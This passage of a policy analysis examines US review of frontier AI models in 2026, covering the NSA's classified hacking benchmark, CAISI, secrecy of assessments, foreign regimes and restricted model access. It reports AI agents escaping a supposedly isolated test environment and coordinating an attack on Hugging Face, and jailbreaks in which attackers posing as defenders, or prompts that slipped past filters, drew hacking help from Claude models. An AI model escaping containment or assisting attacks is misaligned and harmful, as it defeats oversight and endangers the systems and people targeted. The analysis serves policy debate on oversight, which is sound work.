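Ball and Frazier preferred a voluntary test by CAISI two or three weeks before release. If CAISI found that a model threatened important systems, it would warn CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency. CISA's director could then use an existing emergency fund to help hospitals or state governments check their networks, but only if a "specific significant incident" was likely to happen imminently. Few test results would show that such an incident was likely, but the plan does connect the test to help for possible victims, who don't benefit from a score alone.

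### Commerce or the NSA?

CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, was testing unreleased models well before the order. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with CAISI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to suit the new administration. Three more developers signed in May 2026, bringing the total to five.

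By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none. Specialists from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allowed work in classified settings. The total does not show how thorough the evaluations were or whether any developer changed a model because of one.

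A few days after CAISI announced the new agreements, the White House told it to delete the announcement, which officials thought would conflict with the coming order. Gold reports that CAISI also had to stop communicating with the public and attending meetings with other agencies. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a June Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order. A source had already told Axios about a "tug-of-war" between the civilian and national security sides of government (*AI executive action stalled by infighting*, 2026).

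The NSA's supporters point to its skill at hacking. Jim Himes, a Democratic congressman, said in May that it would be "insane" not to give the agency the most capable hacking tools, as Defense One (2026) reported. Its staff also know attack methods that nobody has published, so they can build a harder benchmark. CAISI's supporters reply that it already has the agreements and the right specialists, and that the NSA's secrecy rules would complicate the work. CAISI also has a wider remit, which the Commerce Department says covers biosecurity and chemical weapons as well as cybersecurity. But it has only about 30 staff, a third as many as its British counterpart.

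Trump's order gives the NSA the decision and doesn't mention CAISI by name, although officials must consult its parent agency, NIST. Giving the NSA the decision is defensible for hacking alone. A bigger worry is that the NSA wants to use the models itself. "We want access to all the models," Kosiba said in August. The New York Times reported that month that the NSA was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. An agency that finds a model useful for spying may be slow to recommend changes that would make the model less useful.

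The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges models against it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess models independently and that government agencies make the final decision. These centres have secure buildings and take no money from developers. But they depend on government sponsors, and the paper recommends them partly because they already work with the agencies they would be checking. They would be good at finding technical errors but probably less willing to tell the NSA that its standard was wrong.

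### What escapes review

The White House left open-weight models out of the framework and told developers so on 4 August. The same day, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said he wanted American open models to become "the preferential adoption by planet Earth". He spoke alongside the chief executive of Reflection AI, the maker of Beam, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026).

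This exclusion is hard to justify if the aim is to catch dangers early. Nobody can withdraw published weights, so a review before release matters most for open-weight models. The best counterargument is that these models were still some months behind closed ones at hacking in July, so officials will often have tested something similar already. An American programme also could not make Moonshot or DeepSeek take part. But neither point is a reason to invite American companies that sell access and not those about to publish their weights, since both can decline.

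The order's benchmark measures only cyber abilities, so it may also miss models that are dangerous in other ways. A model that was excellent at virology but mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold. This is less likely because general-purpose models tend to improve at many things together, but developers can now change the balance between abilities. A developer that removed hacking material from its training data more thoroughly than Moonshot did could produce a model with worrying biological abilities that the benchmark missed. Bearman wants the government to consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear abilities, and the ability to speed up AI research. The unpublished framework may already be broader than the order. Axios reports that it refers to "national security risks" without clearly defining them or explaining which models are advanced enough to count.

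Some developers may decline to share their models. In June, Meta was the only major American developer that had not agreed to share its models for review, and officials were emailing the company to press it to do so, according to a New York Times report cited by Reuters. Meta did attend the August meeting, according to Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), but attending did not commit it to anything. The order also leaves many decisions to officials. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that even if every major developer takes part, there could be gaps in coverage if the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short.

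### Models that never leave the company

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, estimates that in early 2026 companies' internal models were about two months ahead of their public ones. The gap can be longer. OpenAI released its o3 model four months after announcing it in December 2024. Safe Superintelligence, founded by an OpenAI co-founder, has never released a model, so a review tied to release would not cover its models.

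The order is ambiguous about models that a company does not plan to release. A company can ask about a model "under development", but the government's 30 days of access come before a planned release to trusted partners, so that period never begins if no release is planned.

Unreleased models can be dangerous. Spies could steal them, and staff could misuse them. They can also do damage during testing. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while the company was testing their hacking ability in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed similar incidents. A review of the finished product a month before launch would have come too late to prevent such an accident.

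The America First Policy Institute offers three remedies:

- Officials could interpret the voluntary framework to include any internal model that matches or beats the company's previous best on the classified benchmark.
- The president could require the top companies to hand such models over to agencies including the NSA and the Treasury.
- Companies could report regularly, perhaps monthly, on how capable their internal models are, how much computing power they devote to running them, and what security weaknesses they have found.

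Joe O'Brien, who co-wrote the IAPS commentary, also wants the benchmarking to cover powerful internal models, whatever the company plans to do with them.

The compulsory handover has a legal problem because the institute names no law that would let the president order it. It would also be difficult in practice. A model changes throughout its training, so somebody has to decide which version to test. A company can't tell whether its model has passed a classified benchmark unless the NSA runs the test or shares it. Sending unfinished models to several agencies also creates more copies for a spy to steal. The Congressional Research Service raises a similar concern about the existing order, which would concentrate sensitive details of models in federal computer systems.

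Cairncross objects to regulation more generally. He said in August that a regulatory regime would "strangle growth" and be obsolete within 48 hours of being adopted. He prefers a flexible structure in which companies and the government exchange information. A monthly report would fit that description well and avoid most of the practical objections, since no model has to leave the company, but officials would have to trust the company's own figures. Even so, it seems the best of the three to try first, because the government may not currently know that a model exists.

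### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord, but Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not. The one-page text calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

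The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the government's AI task force and the companies agreed on some. SpaceX, now xAI's parent company, took part in xAI's place. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what each company promised. By 31 December 2026, it will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

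The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The accord therefore addresses what a model might do by itself, including inside the company. The June order mostly ignores that danger and focuses on what a model could do for a hacker.

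An auditor could be useful if it can see internal models and report what it finds. But the company chooses and presumably pays the auditor, the auditor has no fixed deadline, and the published commitments don't require anyone outside the company to see the results. By contrast, American law determines who may audit a listed company's finances and by what standards, and investors can read the auditor's opinion. The Federal Trade Commission might be able to treat a broken public promise as deception, but it would struggle to prove that a company had broken standards the company wrote for itself.

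Dario Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, called the accord only "a start". Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Both could be right, and the first audits should give some idea of how seriously the companies take that responsibility.

### Britain, the European Union and China

The other main regimes differ from the American one both in their legal force and in what they cover.

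| | United States (Order 14409) | Britain | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers take part? | No | No | Yes, for the largest models sold there | Yes, for public services that could influence opinion |
| Open-weight models | Excluded | Tested, often after release | Covered if large enough | Covered when someone offers them as a public service |
| Models used only inside a company | Unclear | Only if the company agrees | Mostly exempt | Exempt |
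| Main dangers examined | Hacking | Hacking, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control | Hacking, weapons, loss of control, manipulation | Forbidden or harmful content |
| Power to stop a dangerous model | None under the order | None | The Commission can restrict or withdraw it | Regulators can refuse a filing or suspend the service |

The UK AI Security Institute has no legal power to make companies hand over their models. Companies let it test them early because it does the work well and a favourable government report is useful to them. Voluntary access has produced better public evidence than one might expect, including the tests of Mythos Preview and GPT-6.2 Astra.

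This access also depends on the US government. In June, American export controls barred Anthropic from providing Mythos 5 to any entity outside the United States, which on its face included the British government. The institute tested Mythos 5 in July, after the Commerce Department relaxed the ban. Axios reports that it is unclear whether foreign governments can be trusted partners under the new framework. If they can't, Britain may have to wait for some models, even if the developer is willing to share them sooner.

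The EU AI Act gives officials much more power. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, including by attacking it, reduce any serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, though models already on sale by then have until August 2027 to comply.

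Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, appoint experts to evaluate a model, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An American company that sells a large model in Europe must therefore give the Commission information that it can lawfully withhold from the US government.

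Even so, the Act does not require companies to get a licence. They do most of the testing themselves and don't have to wait for approval. Developers can work out in advance whether a model will cross the Act's threshold, but the amount of computing used in training is only a rough guide to danger. The Commission can designate smaller models that it considers equally risky, which helps with models that achieve more with less computing. The NSA's threshold instead relies on a test that tries to measure the danger directly, but outsiders cannot check that test.

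China is the only one of the four that requires something close to approval before launch. Under rules from 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China before it offers the public a generative AI service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. A technical standard from 2024 sets out the tests. The company prepares at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90 per cent of a sample of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a set it ought to answer. The 5 per cent limit prevents a model from passing by refusing everything.

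Most of the 31 risks concern what the model says: subversion, discrimination, false information, or breaches of privacy and copyright. Chinese regulators can keep a chatbot off the market for answering a political question badly, but the filing rules do not require anyone to check whether the model can take over a company's network. A model that was very good at hacking could therefore pass, and these tests would probably not have identified the hacking ability that the British institute found in Kimi K3.1 Pro. The rules also exempt models that a company develops without offering them to the public in China.

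## Should assessments be classified or public?

Executive Order 14409 requires the NSA's benchmark of hacking abilities to be classified. Britain's AISI tests the same abilities and publishes many of its results. Both approaches have merit, partly because a government can keep different parts of an assessment secret. It can withhold the test questions, the results, the threshold at which a model counts as dangerous, or the rules of the process, such as who takes part and who gets the model afterwards.

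| | Best reason for secrecy | Main cost of secrecy | American practice in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions | Models can learn the answers to published questions | Outsiders cannot find bad questions | Mixed: some public benchmarks, some private |
| Results | Details can guide attackers | Defenders get less warning, and errors last longer | Public reports on Chinese models only |
| Threshold | A developer could tune a model to score just below it | Outsiders cannot tell whether officials apply it evenly | Classified |
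| Rules of the process | Some details could help a thief steal a model during testing | Congress and excluded companies cannot challenge decisions | Unclassified but withheld |

### Questions and thresholds

The case for secrecy is strongest for test questions. Max Fenkell, Scale AI's head of policy, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, so Scale kept the DualChem data away from them. Suppose a model could answer half the questions on a 600-question test without having seen them, but 100 leaked into its training data and it memorised the answers. It would get those 100 right and half of the other 500, for a score of 350, or 58 per cent instead of 50.

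If questions from a test of dangerous abilities leak and inflate a model's score, the model looks more dangerous than it is. A leak from a test of safeguards is worse, because a developer could train the model to refuse the leaked requests and little else, and the model would still look safe.

Some test questions are secret because of where they came from. If the NSA put one of its unpublished attack methods in a public test, its targets would learn what to fix. The law also keeps the answers to tests about nuclear weapons secret. But people who write questions make mistakes, and fewer people can catch those mistakes if the questions are secret.

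The argument for a secret threshold is weaker. Secrecy is meant to stop a developer from adjusting a model to score just below the threshold, but a company that submits several models and learns which ones the NSA designates can work out roughly where the threshold is. Secrecy therefore mainly keeps it from everyone else. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director both sets the threshold and applies it. If the NSA were lenient with a model it wanted to use for spying, nobody outside the government could compare the model's score with the threshold. There is no sign that this has happened, but secrecy would probably hide it if it had.

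### Results

The danger of publishing a result depends on how much detail it contains. A score such as "three successes in ten attempts" does not help anyone break into a network, though a criminal may use it to decide which model to pay for. A full record of an attack on real software is close to a set of instructions. It therefore makes sense to publish scores by default and withhold the details of an attack until the flaw is fixed. The testing company Irregular did much the same with the previously unknown flaws that GPT-6 Astra found.

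Published results also let readers judge how far to trust a test. AISI, for example, disclosed its own setup mistake in Zero Energy. According to NIST, when AISI and CAISI assessed Kimi K3 in July, they said their overall estimate of its hacking ability was based on a single benchmark of 41 tasks and was less certain than their estimates for other models. An official who reads a one-page classified summary may see the headline figure without such cautions.

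In June, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. The report relied on several unnamed people, according to *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026), and the instruction itself does not seem to be public.

On 26 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to the national cyber director and the president's science adviser about the report. He supports the NSA's role but asks them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argues that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He also points out that the June order lets the NSA director decide when to share assessments with developers, so a company may not be entitled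 to see its own results.

CAISI has since published assessments of three Chinese models (GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3), guidance on handling incidents, and a draft guide to measuring uplift, all listed by NIST. The GLM-5.2 assessment is 21 pages long, including an appendix on CAISI's methods. The Associated Press therefore overstated the change when it reported in November, in a story carried by ABC News, that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". But NIST lists no assessment of an American model since June.

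The centre seems to have stopped publishing assessments devoted to American models before the reported instruction. The last one on the list appears to be a joint test with Britain of OpenAI's o1, from December 2024. The public has seen only a few of the centre's more than 40 evaluations, so the instruction may mostly have confirmed an existing practice. Nobody in government seems to have explained whether officials later withdrew the instruction, made an exception for Chinese models or never meant it to cover them.

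Budd has therefore got about half of what he asked for. The joint report on Kimi K3 says the model reached step 17 of AISI's 32-step practice attack on average, while "the most cyber-capable U.S. models", which it does not name, reached step 28.5. Security staff at an American hospital can learn from their own government how well a Chinese model hacks, but they have to rely on the developer or on Britain for the same information about an American model.

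CAISI has reason to be careful about publishing embarrassing results for American models, because their developers might stop volunteering unreleased ones. It doesn't need developers' cooperation to test the Chinese models, which anyone can download. But AISI runs the same risk with American developers and publishes results for their models anyway.

### Rules that are unclassified but withheld

Secrecy about the rules is much harder to justify. Officials finished the framework for reviewing models by 1 August. A White House official acknowledged that it was unclassified but said this did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that the order did not require publication and that only participating companies would get the details. Fortune reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected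 to "secret, voluntary rules".

Axios expected the framework to cover cybersecurity, insider threats and confidentiality. Some of those details could help a thief, for example by revealing where officials keep an unreleased model and who can open it, but a few redactions would protect them. Officials may also want to revise a new, voluntary scheme without a public fight over every change. Neither reason for secrecy explains why the public can't know which companies take part or how officials choose the trusted partners.

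Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act. On 1 September it sued the national cyber director's office, the White House science office, and the Commerce and Treasury departments. The group wants the framework's text, the participants' names, the terms on which they take part, and the criteria for access, but its *Complaint* (2026) expressly excludes the classified benchmark and threshold. It argues that excluded companies cannot find out why officials left them out, and that courts cannot review decisions they cannot identify. It also wants the records quickly because companies release new models every few weeks or months.

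The government answered quickly, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, reported on 15 September that it had redacted almost everything in the 132 pages it handed over. The group's lead counsel, Deana El-Mallawany, expected to agree a schedule for further documents "very soon". By early December the framework's text still did not seem to be public.

The group may still obtain more records. The Freedom of Information Act protects internal deliberations and trade secrets, but courts are less willing to let agencies withhold rules they already apply. The government could reply that a voluntary framework is not a set of rules, but that would weaken any claim that the framework is a serious safeguard.

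OpenAI was more open about its own security incident. On 26 August, about six weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face, it published a 37-page report on what had gone wrong. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, OpenAI also invited two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. They used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct how roughly 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on a message board. About 700 of those agents joined the attack. Other developers can use these reports to check their own safeguards, but only companies that have seen the framework can check whether the federal review looks for the same behaviour.

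### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Sometimes a test result is dangerous in itself. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI separately tested their unreleased models' abilities in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private. Each company found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and reported them to the US government before telling the public.

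The public first heard on 2 December from the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director's office. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA separately urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that British and Australian agencies and eight large technology companies also called for a faster move.

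These messages were confusing. In its own notice, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). The agency also told operators to remove several unapproved encryption methods, including some widely used on websites, which an anxious reader could easily have mistaken for the broken ones. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. But people online speculated that banks and much of the internet might become vulnerable within days or weeks, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026).

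The companies disclosed in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026) that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, did not affect the post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. They withheld their methods, the names of the affected algorithms and the exact dates of the discoveries. They had consulted officials closely on "what to disclose and when".

The Record reported that week that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use. The agency saw no immediate threat. Its confirmation adds some credibility because a second government publicly supported the claim. But the agency's information came from a US briefing, and outsiders still had nothing they could check.

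Anthropic had been much more open about another discovery a few days earlier. On 30 November it published four papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards, and one of them described a new attack. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded that the attack did not break the American standards, but that it would probably improve. CyberScoop's *NIST mulls more ‘aggressive’ timeline on PQC migration* (2026) reported that NIST also stood by its standards. Anyone who doubted these judgements could read the papers and check the proofs by computer.

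Anthropic had good reason to treat the two discoveries differently. The lattice attack needs a powerful quantum computer, which nobody has yet, while the withheld weaknesses affect systems that people use every day, so Anthropic was right to withhold the method.

The arguments for and against withholding the names of the algorithms are more evenly balanced. If the companies named them, every group with a good enough model would know where to look. But a bank with a thousand systems to replace needs to know which to replace first, and someone who owns bitcoin cannot tell whether the mathematics behind its signatures is affected. Withholding the names is defensible for a few months, but the companies have not said when they will stop.

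### The reported pause, and the missing rule

The New York Times reported in early December that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies did not announce a pause. Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who has won the Turing Award, argued in Fortune on 4 December for careful disclosure but against slowing research, because nobody can assume a discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The companies cited her in their statement.

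Such a discovery has been kept secret before. In the 1970s, IBM's designers found a powerful way to attack ciphers while working on a new American encryption standard. They strengthened the standard against it and kept the technique secret at the NSA's request. It stayed secret for about 15 years, until academics published it around 1990.

It would probably not last nearly as long now. Two companies have recently found weaknesses separately within months, and Chinese developers are not far behind. Goldwasser's argument therefore seems right against a general halt, which would stop the people best placed to warn defenders and leave everyone else free to continue. It is less convincing against limiting the work to a small team, because even a few months could matter to organisations replacing their encryption. The companies have already restricted access to the findings. The NSA could also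 benefit from keeping a weakness secret, since it spies on foreign communications, but no public evidence shows that this was its motive.

No specific rule seems to have governed the disclosure, and the companies cited none. Executive Order 14409 does not cover what a company should do with a mathematical discovery. The president's classification system covers information the government owns, produces or controls, so a company's own mathematics does not become classified just because it is dangerous. Congress made an exception for nuclear weapon design but not for cryptography. Export controls may restrict sending unpublished code-breaking technology abroad, but they generally do not stop anyone from publishing research. A 2017 White House policy sets out how agencies decide whether to reveal software flaws they know about, but it does not bind private companies.

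Security researchers usually report a flaw to the software maker privately, allow about 90 days for a fix, and then publish. This practice does not work well for a mathematical flaw, because no single company can fix it and replacing the affected systems can take years. The companies and officials therefore had to improvise. They seem to have acted responsibly, but they could also have agreed to tell nobody, and a less careful company could probably have published everything without breaking the law.

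### Designs between secrecy and publicity

The easiest compromise is to publish the method and keep the questions secret. Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) describes a NIST service that grades models on data it does not release elsewhere. NIST published draft methods in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) and asks for comments by 22 February 2027. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a network of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union has also agreed on shared guidance.

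Test questions may not stay secret, because a developer that runs the model on its own computers can record them. Testers therefore need to keep writing new questions. They could publish the old ones, as many exam boards do, and let outsiders check them for mistakes.

Redacted summaries could make classified results more useful, but the agency under scrutiny usually decides what to remove. The 132 pages that Protect Democracy received show how little may remain after redaction. A rule set in advance could require every summary to state the model version, the tools and computing budget, the number of attempts and successes, and any known faults in the test. This information would let a security team judge how seriously to take the result and would give an attacker very little.

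Briefings to Congress are a better way to review the threshold, because members can ask whether it is sensible without publishing it. But members can do little in public with what they learn. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden warned that the government was relying on a secret interpretation of the Patriot Act that would anger Americans, but he could not tell them what it was. They found out two years later, when Edward Snowden leaked documents about the NSA's collection of phone records. A briefing also doesn't help a hospital that needs to know whether to replace its software urgently.

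Outside reviewers with security clearances could examine the questions, the scores and the threshold together. But the government grants the clearances and can stop the reviewers from publishing. At a minimum, they should be free to state whether they agree with the agency's conclusion. Reviewers may also depend on developers for money. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes addressing this with a separate body to accredit and fund them.

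The federation proposes that federally funded research centres check the NSA's judgements, and it names four candidates, including Lincoln Laboratory and the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing. These centres could probably start sooner than a new regulator.

The centres' ties to the government are their weak point. Each must have a long-term relationship with the agency that supports it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026). The Center for Communications and Computing is a particularly poor choice because its sponsor is the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon. The Pentagon itself sponsors the other three.

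The Energy Department's national laboratories would be a better choice. They are also federally funded research centres, they already help to develop classified chemical and biological tests, and they do not answer to the Pentagon. They would need to work alongside the NSA from the first day, because a review that lasts at most 30 days leaves no time for a second one afterwards. They should also be allowed to publish whether they reached the same conclusion as the NSA. Otherwise the laboratories might correct the NSA's mistakes, but outsiders would have no more reason to trust the result.

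## Who should have access to the most capable models?

Once a company or an agency concludes that a model is dangerous, someone has to decide who may still use it. American developers used to make this decision mostly by themselves. In June 2026 the US government intervened twice within two weeks, ordering Anthropic to keep two models from foreigners and asking OpenAI to limit the launch of another model to about 20 companies.

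### Ways of restricting a model

The simplest method is selective release, in which the developer gives some organisations access before everyone else. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages as early as 2019 because it feared disinformation, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI.

Developers can give more people access by checking who users are and relaxing the filters for those who pass. They check identity because attackers and defenders may both ask a model to find a security flaw and prove that it is real, so the model often can't tell them apart. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a 2025 case in which hackers whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese state told Claude that they were doing defensive tests. Claude then did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations.

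OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the response to a request can depend on the user's level of access. In its example, a user asks for a program that demonstrates an attack on a published flaw. GPT-5.5 refuses by default. For an approved defender, it writes the program but won't run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which is available to a smaller group, will also run it. OpenAI trained this version mainly to refuse less, so the company did not expect it to be much better at hacking.

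A developer can also share a model's output without giving users direct access to the model. Since August 2026, Anthropic has let its large business customers scan their code with Mythos 5. They receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs but can't make other requests of the model, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). A criminal with a stolen account would get much less from it than from direct access, but might still find weaknesses in somebody else's code by uploading it.

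Governments can get special versions of models, such as Claude Gov, with looser terms of use. Export controls are legally binding and restrict access largely by nationality and location. All these methods work only if nobody steals the model's parameters.

### What defenders did with Mythos

Anthropic announced its restricted release of Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, in *Project Glasswing* (2026). The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model. In the spring the White House opposed a plan to add about 70 more organisations, citing national security and doubts about whether Anthropic had enough computing power.

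In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It chose them by how much damage an attack on them could do, and each had to meet its security requirements. For most of them, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The Financial Times reported that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency had also received access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

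Anthropic reported in an update to *Project Glasswing* (2026) that by 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or Anthropic rated high or critical. The internet company Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. The model also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview, which reported 6,202 serious flaws. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these. About 91 per cent were real, but only 62 per cent were as serious as reported. At that rate, the 6,202 reports would contain nearly 3,900 serious flaws.

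Repairs went much more slowly. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had fixed 75 of them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, admits verified defenders more broadly but reserves GPT-5.5-Cyber for those who protect critical infrastructure. Its partners include Cisco, Intel and the security company Snyk. OpenAI's May announcement includes praise from these partners but gives no figures for the flaws they found or fixed, so it can't be used to compare the two programmes' results.

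In October Anthropic moved its Glasswing partners into a programme with published rules. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, checking flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
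| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None, because Anthropic reviews applications with the US government |

An individual shows a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. A company that wants to write exploits must also run background checks and control its staff's devices. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a breach of its policies.

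### The June export controls

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went to the public with much stronger filters, which Anthropic deliberately set to block many harmless questions about security to leave a margin for error. Researchers at Amazon found prompts that got past the filters, and Fable 5 then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

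The government heard about this, and at 5.21 pm on Friday 12 June Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complains that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company could not check every customer's nationality at such short notice, so it also cut off the American defenders whom Mythos 5 was supposed to help.

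The Commerce Department can tell an individual company by letter that it needs a licence to export an item. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies the two legal grounds given in one such letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The department's regulations also let it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

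Neither ground had supported an order like this before. The department had never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The order also treated use over the internet as an export, although the department's published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 take the opposite view of cloud software when the user receives no technology or code. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators think it lacks that power now. Concern about Chinese and Russian spies is also a poor reason to require a licence for every foreigner.

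An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. No court seems to have ruled before the controls ended, so the department could impose them again. The department's legal case would be much stronger if a company wanted to send the weights abroad.

The bypass was probably not dangerous enough to justify the order. Anthropic later found that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Those were the company's own tests, but CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also describes the abilities in Amazon's report as nothing new "by all accounts". Officials could reply that Fable 5 had been public for three days, that it was Mythos 5 underneath, and that a wider bypass might have followed. That was a fair reason to hurry, but barring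 foreigners was a poor remedy because an American criminal could use the same prompts.

Anthropic trained a new filter that stops Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocks more ordinary programming work. On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff from the restriction on Mythos 5. On 30 June Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported. Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic also promised the government more early access to its models, computing power, and staff to help with testing in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

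The order barred Anthropic's foreign researchers for two weeks from using the models whose filters the company was trying to fix. The America First Policy Institute estimates that over half of researchers at the top AI companies are foreign nationals. But the letter apparently named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so it would not have stopped the same people from using a successor that had reportedly finished training in late June.

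Before the controls ended, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first such request before a launch. Quartz (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff the government was approving access customer by customer. OpenAI had expected to stagger the release but not to need these approvals, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI had the right to refuse, but it had just seen the government restrict a competitor. It complied and described the arrangement as voluntary, but added that it should not become "the long-term default". The wider release followed in July.

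### Choosing the trusted partners

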